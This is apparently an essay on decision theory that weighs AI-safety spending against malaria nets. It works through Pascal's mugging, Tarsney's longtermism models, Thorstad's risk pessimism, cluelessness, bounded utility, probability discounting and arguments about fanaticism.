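A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw isn't pessimistic. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Physicists make mistakes too, even when lives depend on their calculations. Twelve years after Bethe and others calculated that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, American bomb designers expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7,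 and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The paper's main example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk, put the probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument is reliable enough to justify that number as an overall probability. If society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought that bound needed its own argument. Independent safety arguments help because a disaster would require all of them to fail, and the black-hole analysis has three.

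The mugger might use this reasoning too, because Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶ also comes from an argument that might be flawed. Ord and his colleagues discuss a similar worry, that dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two dangers cancel. Balfour's mugger replies that two probabilities are hardly ever exactly equal. A better answer is that the collider can destroy at most one planet. The extra one-in-a-million chance matters when billions of lives are at stake, but nobody can raise those stakes by promising more, as the mugger can.

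Ord and his colleagues say that even if there is a 90% chance that their own method is mistaken, the one-in-a-billion estimate should still rise to about one in ten million. Karnofsky objected that this argument has the same form as saying that an estimate is 99.99% likely to be nonsense but still worth acting on. He is right about the form, but such an argument does much less harm when the stakes have a limit.

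The formula lowers high estimates for the same reason it raises low ones. Suppose an argument implies a 50% risk of an AI catastrophe and has a 20% chance of being sound, and the risk is 1% if it isn't. The overall risk is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1% = 10.8%. The formula applies to the baseline risk, while Karnofsky's adjustment applies to the good a particular action does, so someone could accept both and become more worried about AI while expecting less from a donation.

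### Tarsney's two models

Another source of error in longtermist estimates is that predictions get worse the further ahead we look. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney compares spending $1 million on global health, which he expects to yield 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it to raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. He assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for those thousand years, the chance would rise by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance by at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

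The benefit of preventing extinction lasts until something cancels it. A later catastrophe might wipe humanity out anyway, or another civilisation might have taken our place if we had died out. If such events happen at a constant rate of *r* per year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*).

In the steady state model, humanity stays on Earth for up to 500 million years, with six billion people living healthy lives at any time. Unless *r* is extremely small, the benefit lasts 1/*r* years on average, so the expected gain in years of healthy life is

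2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6,000,000,000 × 1/*r* = 0.00012/*r*

This beats the 10,000 years from global health only if *r* is below about 0.000000012, or one event in 83 million years. The cubic growth model assumes that our descendants start settling other stars 1,000 years from now, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, and that each star supports 300 million people. The volume they can reach grows with the cube of time, so *r* only has to be below 0.000135, or one event in about 7,400 years.

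The table gives the value of the $1 million for survival as a multiple of its value for global health.

| Cancelling events | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
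| 1 in 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

Nobody knows which row or column is right. Tarsney thinks we should assign at least a one in 1,000 chance that we will settle the stars and, if we do, at least a one in 1,000 chance that the rate will be one event per million years or lower. A thousandth of a thousandth of 47 million is 47, so survival is still much the better option even if we are almost certain of the pessimistic rows. If we add a one in a million chance that each star could support 10²⁵ happy lives on computers, the multiple rises from 47 to about 160 billion.

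Uncertainty therefore restores the longtermist conclusion, but through small probabilities of vast payoffs. The $1 million has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making the difference, and nearly all the value comes from a scenario with a probability of one in a million. Multiplied, these give 2 × 10⁻²⁰, which is lower than the probability Pascal gives to his mugger keeping a promise. Tarsney says that this should make us "slightly uneasy". One referee told him that they might give some of the hopeful assumptions a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, in which case those assumptions would contribute almost nothing. Tarsney considers this overconfident but admits that he can't prove it.

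His figure of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ is deliberately pessimistic, though, and a great deal depends on it. Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound implies that $1 million has a one in 100 million chance of averting a catastrophe. If averting it would let six billion people go on living, the expected gain is 60 years of healthy life for every year that civilisation then lasts. AI safety therefore overtakes global health if civilisation is expected to last at least 167 years from today.

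This calculation doesn't assume that people will settle space, and it doesn't use astronomical numbers. It also passes the thousandfold test. If the chance of averting a catastrophe were a thousand times lower, civilisation would have to last 167,000 years, and many people who accept the original figure would reject that one. The calculation does require us to count future people, since those alive today won't live long enough.

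### If the risk stays high

Many people who want to prioritise existential risk also think that it is very high. David Thorstad argues in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022) that these beliefs fit together badly. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth *v*, and that every century carries the same risk *r*. If we survive this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

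*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v*/*r*

Cutting this century's risk by an amount *d* is therefore worth *d* × *v*/*r*. If the risk is 1% per century, a cut of one percentage point is worth one century of civilisation. If the risk is 20%, the same cut is worth 0.01 ÷ 0.2 = 0.05 centuries, or five years, because another catastrophe will probably come soon. Removing this century's risk entirely is worth one century, however high the risk is.

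This makes the stakes much smaller. With ten billion lives per century and a 20% risk of extinction each century, the expected future holds 50 billion lives instead of Bostrom's 10¹⁶. But this doesn't necessarily reverse the ranking, because civilisation's expected lifespan is still 500 years, three times the 167 years that AI safety needs to match global health on Greaves and MacAskill's estimate. If their lower bound is more than three times too high, global health ranks higher.

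Longtermists usually reply that we live in a "time of perils", after which risk will fall steeply. If it falls to 0.1% per century after this one, surviving this century gives us an expected 1,000 more centuries, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds ten. Thorstad finds the arguments for such a steep fall weak. Tarsney points out that settling space, often proposed as a way to make us safe, would protect us much better against asteroids than against AI or engineered pathogens.

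A defender could say that safe AI would protect us from the other dangers. This is possible, but it is an extra claim about what AI will do, and a high risk today is no evidence for it. Still, the claim doesn't have to be likely to matter. If there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% per century and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%, the expected future is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 15 centuries. That triples the value of reducing the risk now, and a 1% chance is not small enough to make this a Pascal's mugging.

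None of this affects the argument that counts only people alive today, because a catastrophe this century would kill them whether or not another would have come later.

### Several models at once

Karnofsky developed his preference for well-supported conclusions in *Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker builds one model, makes a best guess at each step, and accepts the result. One enormous number can then outweigh everything else. A cluster thinker considers the decision from several perspectives and weighs the conclusions against each other. A perspective that relies on shaky guesses gets limited weight, however large its numbers are, so the mugger can't win by claiming higher stakes.

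GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014) tries to express this approach in terms of expected value. It uses medians instead of means because extremely fat-tailed distributions produce unrealistically high means. This is fine for illustration, but a donor can't rely on medians alone, because they can leave out unlikely but serious outcomes, such as the house fires that people sensibly insure against.

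Applied to AI risk, cluster thinking fairly clearly supports more government spending on AI safety. An American official using ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a donor who counts future people and a forecaster who puts the risk at a few per cent can all agree on that. It is less clear whether AI safety should come before malaria nets, and here they don't agree. A donor who counts only living people puts nets first on most estimates, and so does anyone who distrusts interventions without a track record.

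Karnofsky's formula can be used to calculate how much weight agreement between models deserves. If *n* independent estimates all equal X, and each has an error as large as X, the adjusted value is X/(1 + X²/*n*). For X = 10, one estimate gives 0.1, ten give 0.9 and a hundred give 5. The adjusted value rises only because the estimates are independent, so a hundred estimates that all share the same mistake are no better than one.

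The models of AI safety all rely on a guess about how much risk the money removes. Varying the value of a life, the discount rate or the number of future people doesn't test that guess. Similarly, Jones's ten million simulations varied the inputs but used the same accounting of costs every time, so they couldn't have revealed the tenfold error in his model.

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation have a more formal method for problems where nobody trusts the probabilities. They run each possible policy through thousands of simulated futures and look for one that does acceptably well in as many as possible. They then study the futures in which it fails and try to improve it. Philosophers call the rule behind this method "robust satisficing", where satisficing means settling for good enough.

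The table applies the rule to $1 billion. It counts only living people and assumes malaria nets save a life for every $5,000 spent. The futures are invented, except that the second uses Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound.

| What $1 billion of AI safety work does | All to nets | All to AI safety | Half to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the risk by 0.1 points | 200,000 | 8,200,000 | 4,200,000 |
| Cuts the risk by 0.001 points | 200,000 | 82,000 | 141,000 |
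| Nothing | 200,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Raises the risk by 0.001 points | 200,000 | −82,000 | 59,000 |

If "good enough" means saving at least 50,000 people in every future, nets and the even split pass, but AI safety alone fails. Lempert's group often measures regret instead, which is how far a policy falls short of the best available policy in each future. This reverses the ranking, because nets fall short by eight million lives in the first row, while AI safety never falls short by more than 282,000.

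The regret version is therefore more favourable to AI safety, but only because of the first row, and someone has to decide that the future in that row belongs in the table. If any conceivable future may go in, we could add one in which the mugger is honest, and refusing him would produce more regret than anything else. To keep him out, we have to say that his story is too improbable to include, which is at least a rough judgement of probability. In *Tough Enough?* (2022), a paper on robust satisficing, Andreas Mogensen and Thorstad also ask whether robust satisficing relies implicitly on the probabilities it is supposed to do without, and why anyone should settle for good enough instead of trying to do best.

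### Work that makes things worse

The case in the last row of the table is a real possibility. Safety research can make AI systems more useful and so speed up their development. A test that wrongly suggests a model is safe can persuade a company to release it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, partly to gain influence over its approach to safety. OpenAI went on to lead the AI race, and people still disagree about whether the grant reduced existential risk.

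If an effort might cause a catastrophe as well as avert one, we should subtract the chance of causing it from the chance of averting it. Suppose a researcher has a one in a million chance of averting the catastrophe and a 0.8 in a million chance of causing it. The net chance of averting it is 0.2 in a million, a fifth of the original figure. An expected-value maximiser would still proceed if that beat the alternatives. If the chance of causing the catastrophe were 1.2 in a million, the work would increase the overall risk, and the researcher should do something else.

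We may be unable to tell these cases apart. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes this problem from a less serious one. If you help someone across the road, you might delay a driver and change who is born over the next century. You have no reason to think these effects will be good rather than bad, so it seems reasonable to treat them as cancelling out. AI safety is a case of what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, because we have specific reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them against each other.

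One way to represent uncertainty about a model is with imprecise probabilities, which are ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose our range for the net chance that a $1 million project averts extinction runs from minus one in a million to plus three in a million. Counting only people alive today, the project saves between −8,200 and 24,600 lives in expectation, while the same money spent on malaria nets saves 200. On a popular rule called maximality, we may choose either option, because neither is better on every probability in the range.

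Saving children from malaria affects population, economic growth and much else, and the long-run effects could be far larger than the immediate benefit. Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) argues that if our probabilities for those effects are imprecise enough, we can't even say that the Against Malaria Foundation is a better choice than the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children.

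Anthony DiGiovanni goes further in a 2025 series of essays on the EA Forum, arguing that we are unaware of many ways our actions could affect the far future and only vaguely aware of others. He thinks we therefore can't defend AI safety by saying that careful work is at least slightly more likely to help than to harm, perhaps 51% to 49%, because we have no grounds for such a precise number when we can't list most of the possible outcomes. On his view, impartial concern for everyone who will ever live gives us no reason to prefer AI safety to malaria nets, or the other way round.

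Someone who thinks rational people should always have precise probabilities will reject this. They can point out that we have to choose something, and that a best guess is better than no guess. Tarsney also assumes precise probabilities, and gives a related reply to the worry that future civilisations may drift between good and terrible conditions, making the expected value of survival close to zero. He thinks it would be an improbable coincidence for the good and the bad to balance so closely. This reply depends on precise probabilities, because with imprecise ones the worry doesn't require a close balance, only a range of expected values that includes zero.

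A stronger reply is to look less far ahead. Tarsney cites evidence that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts declines towards chance after about five years but remains better than chance. We have no record of people successfully predicting effects over a thousand years. Extinction would be bad for almost everyone alive today, whatever it would mean for the far future. So cluelessness weakens the longtermist case much more than the case that counts only living people. Anyone making the second case still has to show that a given project helps, which is easier for some projects than others. Protecting an AI system from theft, for example, seems less likely to backfire than research that also makes the system more capable.

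### Unreliable probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers shouldn't act on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They say a probability can be justified in three ways, none of which works here. We can't count past cases, because AI has never caused an extinction. We also have no well-tested theory of the kind we use to calculate an asteroid's orbit. That leaves expert judgement, but a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that someone can estimate the odds of a rare and unprecedented event.

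The subject's history gives them some support. In the comments on Karnofsky's 2011 GiveWell post, Amodei said the existential risks he took seriously were mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war. He doubted he would ever face a practical choice between a charity that reduced existential risk and one that reduced poverty. Fifteen years later, he runs an AI company and wants the industry to slow down. He may well have been right to change his mind, but an estimate of total existential risk made in 2011 would have missed what he now considers one of the main dangers.

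*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Imprecise and contested probabilities are common in risk management, and when a decision is unavoidable, there is nothing better to use. Doing nothing is also a choice, and it makes sense only if the risk is low enough, which is itself a judgment about probability.

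The paper also dismisses the charge of Pascal's mugging on the grounds that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, but Thornley meant his coin example to refute that reply. NASA could have saved the *Challenger* by postponing the launch, whereas no one person can postpone AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would be worth having even if the risk of extinction were negligible. This is close to robust satisficing. Much of what Shulman and Thornley propose would qualify, because better defences against pandemics would save lives even if AI turned out to be harmless. Protecting AI systems from theft probably qualifies too. Delaying advanced AI by ten years does not, since it would sacrifice a great deal if the risk were negligible, so anyone who wants that delay still has to defend a specific estimate of the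 risk.

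## Capping value or ignoring small probabilities

Someone can accept every estimate of what AI safety work achieves and still object to multiplying probabilities by values. In Bostrom's story, Pascal hands over his wallet because he puts no limit on how good an outcome can be and gives some weight to every probability, however small. Philosophers have proposed capping value or ignoring very small probabilities. Either change can let Pascal keep his wallet, but the effect on the case for existential-risk work is harder to predict, and is sometimes the opposite of what a critic of that work would want.

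### A ceiling on value

Let *x* be an amount of good, measured in happy days or in lives, and let *B* be a ceiling on what any amount can be worth. A simple function with this ceiling is

u(*x*) = *x* ÷ (1 + *x*/*B*)

When *x* is small compared with *B*, u(*x*) almost equals *x*. When *x* equals *B*, u(*x*) is half of *B*, and as *x* grows further, u(*x*) approaches *B* without reaching it. Someone with such a bounded utility function still weights outcomes by their probabilities, but uses u(*x*) in place of *x*.

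If the value of every outcome is below a ceiling of *B* happy days, an offer that pays off with probability *p* is worth less than *p* × *B*, whatever the mugger promises. If the wallet is worth one happy day, Pascal should keep it whenever *p* is below 1/*B*. In Bostrom's version *p* is 10⁻¹⁶, so Pascal should keep his wallet if the ceiling is below 10¹⁶ happy days, or about 27 trillion years.

A donor can apply the same function to the good her money does. Spending $1 billion on malaria nets saves 200,000 lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, spending the same sum on AI safety has a one in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. If survival means 10¹⁶ future lives, far above the ceiling *B*, that chance is worth about *B*/100,000. AI safety is therefore worth more than the nets if *B* is above 20 billion lives, about two and a half times the number of people now alive.

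A donor who caps value anywhere between roughly 20 billion and 10 quadrillion lives would fund AI safety over malaria nets and still refuse a mugger who asks for the cost of saving one life in return for a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of a huge payoff. With a ceiling, evidence about effectiveness can also change the decision again. If AI safety were a thousand times less effective, the ceiling would have to be above 20 trillion lives to favor it, and a donor with a ceiling of 100 billion would switch to nets.

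She has no basis for choosing where to put the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, doubt that value has a ceiling at all. Extra years may matter less and less to a person who has already lived for millennia, though Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical even of that. It is harder to believe that saving a stranger matters less because many other people are doing well. A floor on how bad things can get is even less believable, since a further year of misery doesn't seem less bad because there has already been so much.

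### What the world already holds

The calculation above capped the good that the donor does. But Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that we should care about how things turn out, not about how much difference we make. On this view, the cap applies to the value of the whole world, so the result depends on how much good the world will contain regardless of what the donor does.

Suppose that the baseline risk of extinction is 10%, that survival leads to 10¹⁶ lives and extinction to none, and that each child saved by a net counts as one more life. If humanity survives, the world is so close to the ceiling on value that another life adds almost nothing. The nets therefore matter only in the 10% of cases in which humanity dies out. The table gives the value of spending $1 billion on AI safety as a multiple of the value of spending it on nets.

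| Ceiling | Applied to the good the donor does | Applied to all lives from now on | Applied to all lives ever, with 100 billion already lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion lives | 0.05 | 0.5 | 51 |
| 10 billion lives | 0.5 | 5 | 55 |
| 100 billion lives | 5 | 50 | 100 |

With a ceiling of a billion lives, nets beat AI safety by a factor of 20 or lose to it by a factor of 51, depending on what the ceiling covers. AI safety wins in the last column even though the ceiling is lower than the number of people who have already lived. More generally, according to Tarsney, someone with a bounded utility function will tend to prefer even a tiny cut in extinction risk to a sure improvement if the risk is fairly low and survival will probably lead to a very good future. The improvement would probably go to a world that is already very good, where it would add little utility.

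A critic who caps value to escape longtermism may therefore end up with a stronger reason to fund AI safety. That reason is ugly, since it implies that a child's death from malaria matters less because people in the distant future will probably be happy.

The ceiling also makes the importance of human survival depend, strangely, on things we can't affect. Suppose the ceiling is still 100 billion lives and we learn that 10¹⁵ happy aliens live in a distant galaxy. If the first happy life in an empty world is worth one unit, this discovery lowers the value of human survival from about 100 billion units to about 9 million. Bed nets lose value as well, so AI safety still beats them. But compared with a good that has its own separate scale, such as relieving pain, preventing our extinction becomes 11,000 times less important.

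Capping value also gives odd results when no small probabilities are involved. Beckstead and Thomas describe two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is already very close to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years, and one should take the first bet.

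### Ignoring small probabilities

The other repair, ignoring small probabilities, goes back to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. He had posed the puzzle now known as the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, then ¼ × 4, and so on), so the total is infinite, though nobody would pay a fortune to play. In a letter of 1714, Bernoulli suggested that cases with a very small probability should be "neglected and assumed to be zero".

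Bradley Monton revived this idea in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting. He rounds probabilities below a threshold down to zero, however much is at stake, and then maximises expected utility using the remaining probabilities.

Which risks this approach ignores depends on the probability threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within the next day, because such a man ignores that danger. Monton's threshold is about one in two quadrillion (5 × 10⁻¹⁶), though he allows other people to choose differently within reason.

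| Gamble | Probability of making a difference | Buffon's threshold | Monton's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion for AI safety | 1 in 100,000 | Ignored | Counted |
| One career in AI safety | 1 in 1 million | Ignored | Counted |
| $10,000 for AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | Ignored | Counted |
| Balfour's pint | 1 in 1 quadrillion | Ignored | Counted |
| Bostrom's mugger | 1 in 10 quadrillion | Ignored | Ignored |

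Monton's threshold lets him refuse Bostrom's mugger without ruling out a career with a one-in-a-million chance of success. But he still has to buy Balfour's pint, because the chance that buying it works is twice his threshold. Buffon's threshold would let us refuse both muggers, but it would also rule out AI safety work at every scale, from a small donation to a billion-dollar programme. We would also have to ignore the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 500-mile drive, so if safety were the only consideration, we would have no reason to wear a seat belt.

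Moving the threshold doesn't solve this. Beckstead and Thomas point out that with a threshold of one in 100,000 and no ceiling on value, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance can outweigh any certain good if the possible good is large enough. And if the chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives falls just below the threshold, it is no better than a chance just above the threshold of creating one.

### What counts as one outcome

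To apply a probability threshold, one must first decide how finely to divide outcomes. Suppose the devil offers ten more years of happy life with probability ½. Treated as a single outcome, the ten years have a probability far above any threshold. But they could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. Someone who lists these separately ignores them all and has no reason to accept the offer. Barrington (2022) makes the same objection in *Deontological decision theory*, arguing that ignoring improbable states makes decisions depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

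The same thing happens with AI. A 10% risk of catastrophe is far above Buffon's threshold, but if we divide it into 10,000 equally likely scenarios, each has a probability of one in 100,000 and is ignored. Dividing the risk by time has the same effect: a 0.1% risk over a century is ten times Buffon's threshold, but it is only about one in 37 million per day.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better rule, tail discounting, though they don't endorse it. The rule is to rank an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore the very worst and the very best, up to the probability threshold at each end, except to break ties. Splitting an outcome into a thousand near-identical versions no longer makes a difference, because the versions are next to each other in the ranking.

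Tail discounting still implies refusing Bostrom's mugger, because the 10¹⁸ happy days he offers lie in the top 10⁻¹⁶ of outcomes. But if the risk of extinction from AI is 10%, neither extinction nor survival lies wholly in a tail. If a career in AI safety lowers that risk to 9.9999%, tail discounting gives the reduction essentially full weight, even with Buffon's threshold. Tarsney thinks nearly every practical case is like this. For example, a candidate may win without a particular person's vote, and humanity may survive without a particular donation.

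Tail discounting justifies refusing the mugger while still pursuing a career in AI safety, which seems to be the distinction that defenders of AI safety want. But it also justifies accepting the stranger's offer in Thornley's story about God's coin. The coin has a 50% chance of sending everyone to hell, and the stranger offers to lower that chance by half a bajillionth in exchange for your wallet. Heaven and hell both have middling probabilities, so tail discounting ignores neither, and an expected-value maximiser who uses it hands over the wallet. Tarsney concludes that in cases of this kind, tail discounting is just as fanatical as ordinary expected value.

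### One act or many

A threshold can also give different answers depending on how many acts we judge together. Someone who accepts a one in 20,000 risk of death every day, because it falls below Buffon's threshold, has a 63% chance of dying from it within 20,000 days (about 55 years). The essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes that people who reject fanaticism judge a whole policy by its total risk. The lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, which it puts at about one in 100, is large enough to justify always wearing a seat belt, even though the risk on any one drive isn't.

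A career in AI safety is harder to judge this way because a researcher, like the lone donor, doesn't control what everyone else does. The essay itself warns against inferring from seat belt use that people should make arbitrary sacrifices for one-in-a-million chances of a very large payoff.

Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities does not undermine longtermism, and answers three arguments that it does. One is that an individual's chance of making a difference is negligible. She responds with the argument from combined action.

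Another is that the risks themselves are small enough to ignore. This is true of some natural risks, such as a one-in-a-million chance per century of a civilisation-ending asteroid, which falls below Buffon's threshold. But most people in the debate accept estimates of AI risk that are above it. Even Kosonen's cautious figure of 0.1% over a century is high enough, provided we take the century as a whole.

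The remaining argument is that the future looks enormous only because of improbable scenarios, such as settling the galaxy or running minds on computers. Ignoring small probabilities can remove these scenarios. In Tarsney's model of space settlement, nearly all the value of preventing extinction came from possibilities with a probability of about one in a million, which Buffon would have ignored. But the longtermist case does not need them. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, AI safety overtakes global health if we can expect civilisation to last another 167 years, an expectation that does not have to rely on tiny probabilities.

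Kosonen is therefore right for a government, or for anyone else judging the whole effort, as long as the risk and the effect of the money are about as large as these estimates suggest. When a lone donor applies Buffon's threshold to their own chance of making a difference, Kosonen is right only if the donor agrees to count other people's contributions or to judge outcomes by their overall probability.

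### A rule that does refuse

Tarsney describes a version of discounting, called quantile discounting, under which one would refuse the stranger with the coin. It ranks each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and compares the options at each position in the ranking. An option that is better at almost every position is preferred, however much worse it is over the tiny range that remains. Under such a rule, a sure improvement is always preferable to a small enough cut in the risk of extinction, whatever the baseline risk.

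Tarsney then shows that the rule leads in a circle. Suppose a programme will save 1,001 people for certain, and a lottery will draw one of 1,000 tickets. The first trade saves one more person if any ticket except the first is drawn, but 1,000 fewer if the first is drawn. The programme now saves 1,002 people on 999 of the tickets and one person on the first. The second trade makes the same change with the second ticket as the exception, and so on through all the tickets.

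Someone who ignores one-in-1,000 chances accepts every trade, since each trade improves the outcome on all but one ticket. After 1,000 trades, the programme saves exactly 1,000 people on every ticket, so it is certain to save one fewer person than at the start.

Lowering the threshold only makes the circle of preferences longer. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, completing the circle would take about a quadrillion trades, so the person would be hard to exploit, but their preferences still couldn't all be right. Apart from ruling out circular preferences, Tarsney's proof assumes little more than that any outcome could be at least slightly better or worse, and that getting a better outcome for certain is preferable to getting a worse one for certain.

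As in his later work, he prefers the middle position that reason requires neither fanaticism nor its opposite. A person may have no preference between a small cut in risk and a sure good, and let her past choices limit her later ones. She could accept 999 of the trades and then refuse the last because it would leave her with less than she had at the start. On this view, one donor can rationally fund AI safety for a tiny chance of averting extinction while another funds bed nets. That answers the charge that such work is unreasonable, but it doesn't show that existential risk should come first.

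### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value has implausible implications. In their example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

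The argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers, and larger cuts in probability shorten the sequence. If each trade lowers the probability by 1% of its current level, the probability after *n* trades is 0.99ⁿ. It falls below a half after 69 trades, below one in a million after 1,375 and below one in a billion after 2,062. Each trade looks clearly better than stopping, but hardly anyone would swap a guaranteed year for the final ticket.

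There are three possible responses. The first is to accept the whole sequence, which is fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness). The second is to refuse at least one trade, which they call timidity. The third is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The table shows where several people would stop if they judged each trade on its own.

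| Rule | First trade refused | What the trade offers |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility, with a ceiling of a million years | 9th | A billion years instead of 100 million, at 91.4% instead of 92.3% |
| Buffon's threshold, with no ceiling | 917th | Ten times the years, at just under 1 in 10,000 |
| Monton's threshold, with no ceiling | 3,506th | Ten times the years, at just under 1 in 2 quadrillion |
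| Expected value, with no ceiling | None | |

The person with the ceiling turns down 900 million years to avoid lowering his odds by less than one percentage point. The person who follows Buffon stops trading much later, but by then he has exchanged a guaranteed year of life for odds of about one in 10,000, so he will almost certainly die that night. Monton's threshold does not help someone who wants to avoid this.

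A second sequence shows that refusing isn't just a matter of guarding against loss. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. The first change makes it save 10,000 in 99 out of every 100 winning cases and 999 in the other. The second changes those numbers to 100,000 and 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Each change multiplies the number saved by ten in one case and saves one fewer person in another that is 99 times less likely. Anyone who prefers the original raffle to the final one has to deny either that every change is an improvement or that "better than" is transitive.

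Beckstead and Thomas say little in defence of giving up transitivity and aren't inclined to do so, though they think their paradox could reasonably make a reader take the idea more seriously. A familiar difficulty is that if A is better than B, B than C, and C than A, a person holding any of the three always has a reason to swap it, and might pay a little for each swap and end up where she began.

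### The case for fanaticism

Because the alternatives have such serious drawbacks, some philosophers think we should accept the devil's trades despite our discomfort. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) starts with a case meant to make this hard to accept. You have $2,000, which will certainly save a life if you spend it on malaria nets. You could instead fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, positronium might support an endless number of blissful lives, and there is perhaps one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ that your money makes that happen. Wilkinson finds it intuitive to buy the nets, but he argues that funding the research is better.

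His first reply is that intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence. He cites a study in which jurors were just as likely to convict someone on a fingerprint match with a one in 100 chance of being a false positive as on one with a one in a million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. If people can't intuitively distinguish one in 100 from one in a million, or from zero, they probably can't intuitively judge how much weight a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰ deserves.

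This weakens the intuition, but it doesn't show that fanaticism is true. A stronger argument concerns distant places. *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives a version with a planet 500 light-years away that we can't affect. For example, suppose a safe option is certain to create one happy life on Earth, while a risky one has a 2% chance of creating 99 and otherwise creates none. The distant planet has no happy lives if the risky option would succeed. In the other 98% of cases, it has between 1 and 98 happy lives, and each number has an overall probability of 1%.

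When we add up the lives in both places, each total from 2 to 98 has a 1% chance whichever option we choose. The safe option gives a 2% chance of a total of 1 and a 1% chance of 99, while the risky one gives a 1% chance of 1 and a 2% chance of 99. The risky option therefore replaces a 1% chance of one life with a 1% chance of 99, which is plainly better (by the principle of stochastic dominance). If a planet we can't affect shouldn't influence what we do here, the risky option must also be better for the Earth alone. The same argument works for any chance, however small, if the prize is large enough, so it leads to fanaticism.

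Someone who rejects this conclusion has to accept that what they should do on Earth depends on events on the distant planet, or equally in ancient Egypt, as in an older argument of Derek Parfit's that Wilkinson adapts. Wilkinson adds that many opponents of fanaticism face a worse problem. On their view, they should choose the risky option while they are uncertain about the past, even though they know they would choose the safe one whatever they learned about it.

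### Why the principle breaks down

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, agrees that the argument is powerful but shows that its main premise can't be true without exceptions. In gamble W, a version of the St Petersburg gamble, the prizes are 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives. Gamble X has the same probabilities but always gives one life fewer, so its prizes are 1, 3, 7 and so on. W is obviously better than X. If distant places don't matter, playing W both here and in another galaxy must be better than playing X in both.

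Russell links the two plays of X with one extra coin. If it lands heads, the X played here gives one life, and the X played far away gives twice W's prize, minus one. If it lands tails, the two swap roles. Each play of X still has the right probabilities on its own. But together they give 1 + (2W − 1) = 2W lives however the coins fall, the same as two plays of W, so the pair that should have been worse is equally good.

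We could say that distant places don't matter when gambles have finitely many possible outcomes, and make an exception for gambles like these, which have infinitely many. Fanaticism still follows from this restricted principle. Russell finds the situation unstable, because the principles are inconsistent with fanaticism in their general form but support it in their restricted form. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and thinks every consistent view is very strange.

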